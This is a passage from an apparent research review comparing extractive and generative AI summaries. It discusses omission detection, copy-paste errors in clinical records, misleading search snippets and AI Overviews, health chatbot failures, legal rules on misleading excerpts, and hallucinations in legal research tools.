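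A follow-up by the same group added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either. Later experiments had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges decide between two answers without reading the text. The judges saw only arguments and short quotations supplied by people who had read it. They chose correctly in 84% of cases when two people argued for opposing answers, and in 74% when one person argued for a single answer, which was correct half of the time.

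Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate.

The 74% accuracy shows the risk of one-sided selection, because judges who saw genuine quotations were still wrong 26% of the time. When an opponent could quote other passages, the error rate fell to 16%. But the judges knew that there were two possible answers and that someone might be arguing for the wrong one, a warning that a doctor reading "no known drug allergies" in an extract doesn't get.

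### What a source link can reveal

Readers can follow a link from a displayed sentence to its place in the source and check the wording, date and context. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin timed people checking citations and found that exact quotations made this faster. But an omitted sentence has no link, so a doctor can follow every link in an extract and still miss an allergy that was left out.

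Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone, where the residents edited summaries, has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note. This is a sensible response to the invented content that the residents had left in. The hospital plans a randomized trial, but it will compare doctors who have the whole summary tool with doctors who don't, so it won't isolate the effect of the links.

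Marking a suspicious sentence may not be enough to get it corrected. Bedi and colleagues tested software that marks likely hallucinations in red. Clinicians edited hallucinated sentences at similar rates whether or not the software marked them. The trial was small and focused on omissions, so a larger one might find a benefit.

Language models also have difficulty noticing missing text. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test in which models receive an original document and an edited version side by side. The models found insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5% but scored far lower on deletions. The proposed explanation is that models work by attending to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves no text to attend to. Models did better when placeholders marked where text had been removed.

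Unlike free generation, extraction lets software identify exactly which sentences the model copied and mark every gap, for example with "12 sentences omitted" and a button that reveals them. These markers would at least show readers where to look. They would work best for a short guideline. In a record of several hundred pages, nearly everything would be omitted, so the markers would give little guidance.

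### Surrounding sentences

Showing the sentences around each copied passage can restore a nearby condition or the noun a pronoun refers to. The test of heart and diabetes guidelines by Zhang, Chen and colleagues is some evidence for this, since the full guideline sections supported far more of the models' claims than the short quotations did.

A fact that changes the meaning of a passage can also be much further away. Fox and colleagues mapped where each of 1,791 facts appeared in notes of medical consultations. They found 32% of the facts in more than one place, and a second full mention was almost always under a different heading. This repetition gives a model that selects sentences two chances to find the fact. But if the two mentions disagree, the sentences next to one of them will probably not reveal the conflict.

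Repetition can also hide an omission. In one example, the researchers deleted an important finding from the examination section of a note, but the doctor's conclusions further down still referred to it. The examination section read normally, and none of the automatic checks flagged the gap.

Extra context also takes time to read, and the extracts that best preserve important content are already long. It is unknown how many more omissions doctors would catch if they could also see the surrounding sentences.

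### A second search for missing facts

Another remedy is to have a second model check the extract against the source for omissions. Asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking, using 293 notes from which they had removed a fact and 202 in which they had added or altered one. They measured how often a model scored the faulty note below the same note without the fault, where 0.5 is chance. The results were 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for omissions. Rewording the prompt, taking repeated votes and improving the prompt automatically did not produce usable detection.

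Models did better with a more specific task, in which they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. A version run as a series of separate steps detected 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single-prompt version detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Even the single-prompt version missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions, so a note that passes the check may well be incomplete.

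The design of the second search strongly affects how many real omissions it finds. *OmitEHR* compared its method with one that uses GPT-5-mini as a judge on 25 hospital summaries. Each method suggested ten possible omissions per summary, and about four times as many of OmitEHR's were confirmed by both clinicians. OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, compared with 12 for the GPT-5-mini method. On average, though, more than four of OmitEHR's ten suggestions were confirmed by neither clinician, and a busy doctor might start to ignore a list with that many false leads.

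Finding an omission also doesn't ensure that the doctor adds it to the summary. Clinicians in the trial by Bedi and colleagues themselves found 60.3% of the omissions with software flags and about half without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). According to a model's check of the edited summaries, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without flags.

These tools look for any important fact that is missing. A narrower search would look only for passages that contradict the selected ones. If an extract says "no known drug allergies", for instance, the second model would look for any entry that records a reaction to a drug. This gives the model something definite to find, which helped in the tests by Fox and colleagues. The debate experiments also suggest that readers benefit from seeing opposing passages. The narrower search would miss relevant facts that contradict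 nothing in the extract, such as an unmentioned kidney problem.

Software that flags more of the source misses fewer omissions, but it can leave the reader with most of the source to read. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the software had to flag 29% of the sentences in conversations between doctors and patients to miss fewer than 15% of omissions. For the three sets of longer documents, it had to flag 62% to 72%.

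## Harm from copied text in everyday use

No trial has measured how often readers make wrong decisions because something was missing from an extract. But clinicians, search engines and simple chatbots copied text word for word long before language models did, and researchers and reporters have recorded some of the results.

### Copy and paste in patient records

American clinicians usually write a separate note for each visit or each day of a hospital stay, and much of what belongs in it is already in the previous note. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured this reuse in 104 million notes about almost two million patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system between 2015 and 2020. Their software marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record,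 and these runs made up 50.1% of the text. The share grew from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020.

A little under half of the duplicated text came from a different author's note, though some of that was probably standard template wording. The software could not detect paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher. It may differ in other health systems.

These figures measure how much text is copied, and most of that text may well be correct. A line recording an appendix operation in 1998 is still true when it is copied into a tenth note. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a rational response to software that scatters a patient's history over many notes. Notes of telephone calls contain little duplicated text, but each adds only 42 new words on average, so a doctor has to open about 12 of them to find 500 new words. If copying were banned, doctors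 would have to do more of this searching.

Clinicians mostly want to keep copying and pasting in health records. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 publications and found that 66% to 90% of clinicians did it routinely. In one survey, nearly 80% of physicians agreed that it had improved the documentation of the whole hospital stay, and 82% agreed that it should continue. The 22 clinicians and students interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) valued the tools, which one called "a survival mechanism", for saving time and giving continuity to teams caring for the same patient.

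Some interviewees also preferred to copy complicated findings, such as a radiologist's report, because rewording them could introduce mistakes. Designers of extraction tools make the same argument. But all 22 interviewees said that copying can add errors to a note, and some admitted forgetting to update text they had pasted.

### How an old sentence leads to a wrong decision

*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a case from an American teaching hospital. The article appeared on PSNet, the patient safety website of a US government health agency.

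1. A 77-year-old woman came to the hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration after chemotherapy. She had once had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The last line of the intern's note said that she would receive heparin to prevent clots, but nobody ordered it.
2. A different team took over the next day, and its intern copied the plan into a new note.
3. The team copied the same note on four consecutive days, and two more senior doctors co-signed it.
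4. The woman went home without having received any heparin. Two days later she was back with a pulmonary embolism.

When the first intern wrote the sentence about heparin, it accurately stated what the doctors intended. After several days of copying, it seemed to describe treatment the patient was getting. The original mistake was the missing order, and Hersh points out that a plan can go unexecuted with paper records too. Heparin might also not have prevented the clot. Copying contributed by making each day's note look like fresh confirmation, and the doctors discovered the omission only when they checked the medication record after she returned.

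An extraction tool would have had trouble with this record. It would have found the heparin plan in several notes, but probably no sentence stating that she had not received the drug. The only sign that she had not received it was a missing entry in the medication record, and a tool cannot quote an entry that does not exist.

*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes an emergency doctor who was treating a 78-year-old man for chest pain and saw "PE" under his past medical history. The doctor took this to mean pulmonary embolism and ordered a CT scan to look for another, but the man said he had never had one. The doctor then traced the letters back almost ten years to a note in which they clearly stood for "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted them under the wrong heading, and later notes repeated them until they reached the man's list of medical problems.

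The man came to no harm, and the doctor added a correction to his record. Hirschtick doubts that this fixed the problem, because the record still contained many notes with the false diagnosis and only one correcting it. Any tool that treats repetition as a sign of importance or reliability would favour the false diagnosis.

PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a case with much worse consequences. A 38-year-old man was in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From the fifth to the tenth day, the software filled in his doctors' notes with the same physical examination from an earlier note, including the phrase "moves all extremities". On the ninth day, a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs. He was not scanned again until the thirteenth day, when the scan showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord. Surgeons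 operated at once, but six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck.

Copying was one of several failures in this case. An earlier scan had shown a small amount of blood or fluid around the spine, but no doctor mentioned it in the notes. The nurse wrote that the team was aware of the paralysis, but may have told the wrong team or nobody. The commentary on the case cites a study in which doctors viewed fewer than 20% of nurses' notes, so the doctors may never have seen the nurse's note that contradicted the copied examination.

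Hersh would allow doctors to copy verified facts about the past, such as an old operation, but not findings that are likely to change, such as those from a physical examination. Extraction tools could make a similar distinction. Software that can find duplicated text can also find when a sentence first appeared, and could show the reader that "moves all extremities" has not changed since the fifth day. Two of the four recommendations in the review by Tsou and colleagues are to make copied text easy to identify and to make its origin easy to find.

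### How often copying injures patients

Injuries from copied text are much harder to count than the copying itself. The best figure in the review comes from a study of 212,165 primary care visits at two large medical centres. The researchers looked for patients who needed unplanned care within 14 days and identified 190 cases in which the first doctor had missed a diagnosis despite having enough information to make it. The doctor had copied earlier notes in 7.4% of these cases, and copying mistakes contributed to the missed diagnosis in 35.7% of those. That is about five cases, or one in every 42,000 visits.

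This rate is probably too low, because the method misses any harm that takes longer than two weeks to appear. Harm took longer than that for another patient in the review, whom an emergency department had told to see a primary care doctor for a heart test. The doctor missed the heart disease and pasted the same assessment and plan into the notes of 12 visits over two years, and the patient died of a heart attack. Five cases are also too few for a reliable rate, and the study gave no details of the mistakes or what happened to the patients.

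The organisation behind the review also examined 12 incidents that healthcare providers had reported to it between 2013 and 2015. None involved serious harm. In several, staff had copied test results into the wrong patient's record, which could have caused a wrong diagnosis if nobody had noticed. Tsou and colleagues conclude that direct evidence of risk to patients "remains sparse".

A study of diabetes care in the same review suggests that copied text can also do less obvious harm. Patients reached their blood sugar target sooner when their notes contained newly written records of advice on diet and exercise, but copied records of such advice were not associated with better control. The most likely explanation is that a copied record often shows only that somebody gave the advice once, although doctors who write new text may also differ in other ways.

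### Search results that quote web pages

A Google featured snippet is a box above the search results that, according to Google, shows a small piece of a website to answer the user's question. Google's software chooses the extract. In 2021, users discovered that a snippet on seizures presented a list of things not to do as instructions, as Robertson (2022) reports in The Verge article *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*.

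Every item in that list could have passed a check for exact wording. The words "do not" were missing because they were in the heading. Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search at Google, said its software needed to "appropriately extract enough of the context". He also conceded that a new feature, which compares a snippet with other highly ranked pages, would not have prevented the error.

Writers of source documents can prevent this harm by wording each warning so that it is correct without its heading. The section on what to avoid in *First Aid for Seizures*, a page from the main US public health agency, the CDC, includes the line "Don't hold the person down". Because the line itself contains "Don't", it remains correct even if software copies it without the heading.

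A user's question can also put accurate copied text in a false context. Gizmodo's *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches* describes a search for "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" that returned the CDC's advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The CDC was describing how to use tweezers. Google's example was a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which returned the true date of Lincoln's death. Google trained its software to show no snippet for such questions and reported a 40% drop in these cases.

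In *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) compared copied answers with the pages they came from. They asked Google what to do about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and someone who is not breathing, and collected 27 different answers from snippets and the related questions below them. They checked each answer and its source page against international first aid guidelines. The table counts only instructions that fully matched the guidelines.

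| Instruction | Google's answers | Source pages |
|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services (all five topics) | 3 of 27 | 23 of 27 |
| Press directly on the wound (bleeding) | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Put something soft under the head (seizure) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Do not restrain the person (seizure) | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Do not force anything between the teeth (seizure) | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The seizure answers included the advice about padding every time the source page had it, but left out most of the prohibitions and all of the instructions to call for help. Birkun and Gautam think this is because the software takes the single passage that most resembles the question. The CDC's page, for example, has separate lists of steps to take, reasons to call an ambulance and things to avoid, so a tool that answered "what to do" with the first list would leave out the other two.

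Omission explains only part of the bad advice. Two-thirds of the answers included something that contradicted the guidelines or was suitable only for a trained person, such as home remedies for chest pain or a tourniquet for bleeding. Some of the source pages also contained harmful recommendations, which would be dangerous even if copied exactly.

An earlier study found similarly poor results for medicines. *The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks* (Nguyen, 2021) compared snippets about ten drugs with the official American medication guides. Answers about how to take a drug scored lowest, at under 25% for both accuracy and completeness. Nguyen did not compare the snippets with their source pages, so the scores combine the effects of poor text selection and poor sources.

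### Lost context and generated wording in AI Overviews

Google now also places AI Overviews, which a model writes in its own words, above many search results. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that one Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports that another Overview wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

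The model seems to have generated these two errors rather than copied them. Both are false statements, whereas the seizure snippet copied true statements that were misleading without their heading. But the reports include no comparison of the Overviews with the pages they cited, so the cause is uncertain. If the model found the low-fat advice on a page about a different condition, a tool that could only copy might have quoted that page and misled the same patients.

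A third case probably involved lost context. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that an Overview gave bogus information about liver function tests. *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws* (Edwards, 2026) adds that such answers could lead seriously ill people to think they were healthy. The normal range for a liver test can depend on the patient and the laboratory, and a normal result does not rule out disease. A table of normal values copied from a good medical page could therefore give the same false reassurance.

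Google's defence fits that reading for some of the answers. According to eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash*, the company's review found that high-quality websites supported many of the answers. Experts replied that context and the patient's circumstances mattered more. Google removed AI Overviews for certain liver searches, but slightly different wording still produced them.

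Google also said that many of the newspaper's examples were incomplete screenshots and that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. It published no figures with that comparison. If it is right, copying gave Google's users no overall advantage in accuracy, but an average gives a wrong date in a celebrity's biography the same weight as wrong advice to a cancer patient.

### Chatbots with prewritten replies

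Some health chatbots choose each reply from a set written by experts, much like an extraction tool with a very small source. In 2018, BBC technology reporter Geoff White tested two mental health apps, Woebot and Wysa, which were supposed to recognise dangerous situations. HerFamily reports that both failed to react properly to a message from a supposed 12-year-old who was being sexually abused. Neither told the apparent victim to seek emergency help, according to a case study in *2.3.1 Safety*, and England's Children's Commissioner said the apps were not "fit for purpose" for children.

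In another test, the user told Woebot about vomiting to lose weight, and it replied, "Sounds like a lot going on!" That reply might suit someone describing a stressful week, but the software chose it without recognising what the message meant. BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots* notes that a fix followed, and that even prewritten answers can easily harm vulnerable people.

A library of replies can fail because it contains no suitable reply or because the software picks the wrong one. Experts can fill a gap in the library by writing an emergency message. Picking the right reply depends on how well the software interprets the user's message, and current language models do this far better than the apps of 2018 did. A designer could therefore have a model choose among replies that clinicians have written, which is pointer selection with a different kind of source.

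Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered on its website, failed differently. Researchers had designed it to deliver an eating disorder prevention programme using only prewritten replies. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," one of them, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023). NEDA had tested Tessa in a randomized trial with 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). But in 2023, users found that it was recommending weekly weighing, calorie tracking and the use of callipers to measure body fat, and NEDA withdrew it.

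Fitzsimmons-Craft said the weight-loss advice was not part of her team's programme and she did not know how it got there, the Houston Herald reported. The head of Cass, the company that ran Tessa, then told NPR that a "systems upgrade" the year before had added a feature that could generate new answers. He said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had made the change without the charity's knowledge or approval, according to the same NPR report, carried by WYSU (2023).

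The harmful advice therefore almost certainly came from the new feature, although nobody has published a log that proves it. The public was using a different chatbot from the restricted one tested in the trial. A hospital that buys an extraction tool faces the same risk with every update, unless software outside the model enforces the restriction and someone checks that it is still in place.

A copying rule alone might not have protected Tessa's users. Reputable health websites often advise people to cut down on sugar and count calories, and a tool that copied from those sites could have shown that advice to someone with an eating disorder. The original design was safer because its small library, written for these users, contained no such advice.

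Later tests of Wysa do not show whether prewritten replies are safer. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rated the app an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers in 2026, after researchers posing as 13-year-olds found that it played adult sexual games with them. This result is hard to compare with the BBC's earlier test because the app had changed a great deal since then and the testers sent different messages.

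### Cases without totals

None of the reports on these chatbot and AI Overview cases includes a failure rate. White chose messages that would expose a weakness, so his tests do not show what share of real disclosures the apps missed. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, but Gizmodo notes that outsiders cannot tell how many received the harmful advice. The Guardian's examples do not show how many health searches produced a dangerous answer, or whether anyone acted on one.

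The number of published cases is also a poor guide to whether copying or free generation does more harm, because a case becomes public only if somebody notices the error and reports it. Calorie advice from an eating-disorder charity is easy to notice and to prove with a screenshot. A first aid answer that leaves out the instruction to call an ambulance looks normal, and a bystander who follows it may never learn that the source page included that instruction. Published cases therefore probably understate the harm from omissions. A fair comparison would need a random sample of answers from both kinds of tool, reviewers who read the full sources, and a record of what users did next.

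## Misleading excerpts and AI tools in law and finance

American law had rules about accurate but misleading excerpts long before AI tools produced them. These rules are useful to designers because they try to define when an omission makes a true statement misleading, which can't be determined by checking that an excerpt's words match its source.

### Completing a statement in court

When one side in a trial presents all or part of a statement, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the other side require the introduction of any other part or statement "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" (current text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*). The original advisory note, which appears in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), gives two reasons for the rule: taking words out of context creates a misleading impression, and a correction later in the trial may come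 too late to repair it.

The official note on the rule's 2023 amendment, reprinted in *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023), gives a murder case as an example. The defendant admits that he owned the murder weapon but says in the same statement that he sold it months before the murder. If the prosecution presents only the first part, jurors will think he admitted owning the weapon at the time of the murder, even though the excerpt quotes him accurately.

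Before the amendment, some courts let the prosecution keep out the rest of such a statement as hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Since December 2023, the defence can introduce the rest despite a hearsay objection. It can also use the rest as proof that he sold the weapon, because the rest corrects the false impression only if it is true. The committee reasoned that a party that presents a distortion gives up its right to object to the correction. The amendment also extended the rule from written and recorded statements to all others, including unrecorded conversations, if the party asking for completion can prove that someone made the statement.

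The rule brings in a statement that the first party left out only if it corrects a false impression about the one the court has heard. Merely contradicting that statement is not enough. For example, if a defendant denied guilt and later confessed, the prosecution can present the confession without the denial.

This test would be too lenient for an extraction tool in a hospital. In the penicillin example, the 2024 entry contradicts the 2019 entry without changing its meaning, but a doctor needs to see both. Trials can use a narrower test because the other side may still pursue the matter in cross-examination or in its own case, as the original note points out. The other side also has lawyers who want to find what is missing, while a doctor or investor who reads an extract alone has no opponent to look for omissions.

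### Half-truths and silence in securities law

Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, covers statements made in connection with buying or selling securities such as shares. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and also leaving out a material fact if the statements made would be misleading without it. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

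The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), held that this second prohibition covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification, while a pure omission is silence that has no particular meaning in the circumstances. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake. Telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, and telling them nothing is a pure omission. The Court also gave an example of a half-truth from contract law, in which a seller mentions two possible new roads near a property but not a third that might run through it.

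Macquarie owned a company whose large terminals stored liquids, including a fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016, a UN agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur content of shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this fuel oil was declining. Its share price fell by about 41%, and Moab Partners, an investor, sued.

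The SEC's Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. Moab and the US government argued that investors know about this requirement, so silence about a trend would itself mislead them. The Court unanimously rejected the argument because Rule 10b-5(b) covers an omission only if it makes a statement the company made misleading. The ruling was about the rule's wording, and the Court did not find that investors ignore silence. An investor who knows that a report must describe known trends may well conclude from silence that there are none, as a doctor might conclude from an empty allergy field that a patient has no allergies.

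Other provisions do penalize silence. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act creates liability when a registration statement, which a company files before offering securities to the public, leaves out a fact that the law requires it to include. The SEC can also enforce Item 303 itself. Both provisions depend on someone deciding in advance what a company must disclose, much as a mandatory field in an extraction tool depends on a designer deciding what every output must show.

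An extract nearly always makes some statement, so a missing qualification can turn it into a half-truth. If the extract leaves out a whole subject, that is closer to a pure omission. This legal distinction is a poor guide to the size of the loss, since anyone who held Macquarie's shares through the fall lost money either way. The ruling also doesn't give designers a test they could program, because the Court left open when a statement is misleading as a half-truth.

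### A record quarter

Suppose a company's finance chief says on an earnings call, "Revenue reached a record $120 million this quarter. The record came from a one-time sale of patents for $30 million." The company's revenue was $100 million in the same quarter a year earlier, when it sold no patents.

| What the tool shows | Exact copy? | What an investor would conclude | Closest legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
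| Both sentences | Yes | Revenue apart from the sale fell by 10% | Complete statement |
| Only the first sentence | Yes | Revenue grew by 20% | Half-truth |
| Passages on other subjects | Yes | Nothing about revenue | Pure omission |
| "Revenue reached a record $150 million" | No | Revenue grew by 50% | Untrue statement |

An investor who sees only the first sentence might expect three more quarters like this one and value the company at twice its annual revenue, or $960 million. An investor who also sees the second sentence would get $720 million by the same method, plus the $30 million from the patents, for a total of $750 million. The first valuation is 28% too high, even though the software copied the sentence exactly. Enforced copying prevents only the error in the last row.

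Copying each sentence together with the next one would prevent the half-truth in this example, but it would not help if a chief executive announced a record at the start of a call and the finance chief explained it much later. A coverage guarantee would not reliably solve the problem either. If a call has five important sentences, an extract can omit the one about the patents and still meet an 80% coverage target.

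A designer could also require every sentence about revenue or profit to appear with any that mention one-time items. Software could find many sentences about one-time items by searching for terms such as "one-time" and "non-recurring". It would miss a speaker who said only "we don't have any more patents to sell".

### Fair and balanced communication

A US brokerage firm that sends such an extract to clients must also follow the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a firm's communications to be fair and balanced and to provide a sound basis for evaluating an investment. The firm may not leave out a material fact or qualification if doing so would make the communication misleading in context. It must also balance its treatment of risks and potential benefits. An extract made only of good news could therefore break the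 rule even if no single sentence needed a qualification.

A firm that copies text must still meet these content standards, even when it doesn't have to file the text with FINRA. Reprints and excerpts of articles by independent publishers are exempt from filing if the firm hasn't commissioned or materially altered them. The firm can alter a reprint to correct factual errors or meet regulatory standards, including balance, without losing the exemption.

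Rule 2210 also lets a firm put information in a footnote only if this doesn't make the communication harder for an investor to understand. A tool that displays "record $120 million" and leaves the patent sale behind a link raises the same concern, because the investor may never open the link. For some subjects, the rule specifies what must appear. When a firm compares investments for retail customers, for example, it must disclose all material differences, including costs, liquidity and tax features where they apply. Designers could make the items on this list mandatory fields.

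These duties cover what a brokerage firm sends to investors, but not an extract that its own analyst reads before recommending a share. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* notes that a separate rule sets similar standards for municipal securities dealers. The SEC's marketing rule covers investment advisers. It also prohibits misleading omissions in advertisements and requires advisers who advertise potential benefits to treat material risks fairly.

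### AI legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis, one of the two dominant sellers of legal research in the United States, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that tool and two from its rival Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, so they generate new text rather than only copying their sources.

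The researchers asked 202 questions. Eighty were on general legal research, including questions from bar exam preparation, and 70 were on law that varies by place or has changed over time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not select ones that the tools got wrong, and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the earlier grades, and agreed with 85.4% of those grades.

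The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support its claims. For example, a hypothetical answer that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. Because false statements count even when they match the supplied text, an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled decision as current law is also a hallucination under this definition. The study counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, replied with something irrelevant or cited nothing for its key claims.

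| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. It could draw only on articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two tools could search cases and statutes. A small library makes it easier to control what a tool can copy or paraphrase, but the tool will have nothing suitable for many questions.

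Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so length may explain part of the gap in their hallucination rates. A longer answer has more statements that could be wrong, and a single wrong statement was enough for the answer to count as a hallucination. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without access to a database. The journal version, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), reports the same range of 17% to 33% for the legal tools.

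These rates don't measure how often the tools left out an exception or a dissent. The graders marked a partial answer as correct if what it contained was true and relevant, so an omission counted against a tool only if it made the answer false or its citation misleading.

### How much copying could prevent

Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and identified likely causes, sometimes more than one for the same answer.

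| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | Would copying help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% | No |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% | No |
| The model misread or misapplied a source | 28% | 61% | 49% | Often |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% | Not reliably |

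Copying would help Westlaw's tool most, because it often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Lexis+ AI's hallucinations more often came from relying on the wrong documents, and quoting those exactly would not answer the question. The 61% and 28% are rough upper limits on the share of hallucinations that copying could prevent, because some of the misread sources were also the wrong ones.

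The study's definitions would also make a tool that only copied text look better than it was. If the tool displayed an irrelevant passage with no claim that the passage supported anything, graders might classify the answer as incomplete instead of hallucinated, even though the lawyer would still lack the right authority.

### Invented text and real authorities

Copying or looking up text prevents AI tools from inventing cases, rules and quotations. For example, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that made certain filing deadlines jurisdictional, roughly meaning that a court cannot excuse a late filing. No such paragraph exists, so software that looked it up would have found nothing to display.

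However, Magesh and colleagues think the false paragraph came from a real document, a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the tool had retrieved. A later Supreme Court decision probably made that decision invalid on this point. A tool limited to copying might have quoted the old decision word for word and left the lawyer with the same wrong rule.

Copying can prevent a misreading if the software copies enough of the passage. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing what Linden, the company behind the game, had announced. A lawyer who saw the full passage would have known this from the words "Linden announced that". An excerpt without those words would have misled in the same way as the tool's answer.

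Even full sentences can mislead, because appeal courts usually describe a lower court's decision before they affirm or reverse it. In one answer, Westlaw's tool attributed a trial court's ruling to the Alaska Supreme Court, which had actually reversed it. The ruling had denied damages for emotional harm after a misdiagnosis. An extract could cause the same error if it included the Supreme Court's summary of the trial but left out its decision on the appeal.

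Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake with a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land. It described the law as if it were in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. The description came from the parts of the opinion that set out and analysed the facts. A lawyer could have checked every word of such a description against the opinion and still advised a client to obey a law that was no longer in force.

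Sometimes the missing limit is in the next sentence. Ask Practical Law AI answered yes when asked whether people under restraining orders for domestic violence can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. The article it cited said that federal law prohibits them from possessing guns, but the next sentence began with "However" and reported that the Fifth Circuit had found this law unconstitutional. Copying only the first statement would create a half-truth, like quoting the record revenue without the patent sale.

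The qualification is now also out of date, because the US Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision and upheld the law in June 2024. A tool that copied both sentences from an old version of the article would now mislead a lawyer more than one that copied only the first.

### Warning signs on overruled cases

Legal publishers already mark cases that courts have overruled, and an extraction tool could display this mark as a mandatory field beside every quotation. The mark would help when the quotation comes from an overruled case, but not when it comes from a valid decision that describes the old rule, as some do.

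In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions as current law. The standard came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a decision that described *Casey*. *Reynolds* carried a positive mark because no court had overturned it. In the main test, Lexis+ AI presented an old California rule on searching vehicles as valid while citing the case that had overruled it.

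Westlaw's tool, by contrast, sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote the answer, and left out any that carried a red flag. Lawyers therefore had no citation to check for some of the claims most likely to be false. Extraction would be safer here, because each copied passage keeps its link to the source and the flag can appear beside it.

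One rule the tool presented this way concerned when a court can decide related claims together. The Missouri Supreme Court had abandoned it, but a dissenting opinion in the same case apparently favoured keeping it. Sentences from a dissent are genuine text from a leading case, but they are not the law. An extraction tool would have to label each passage as majority or dissent, and identify where the court is only describing someone else's argument.

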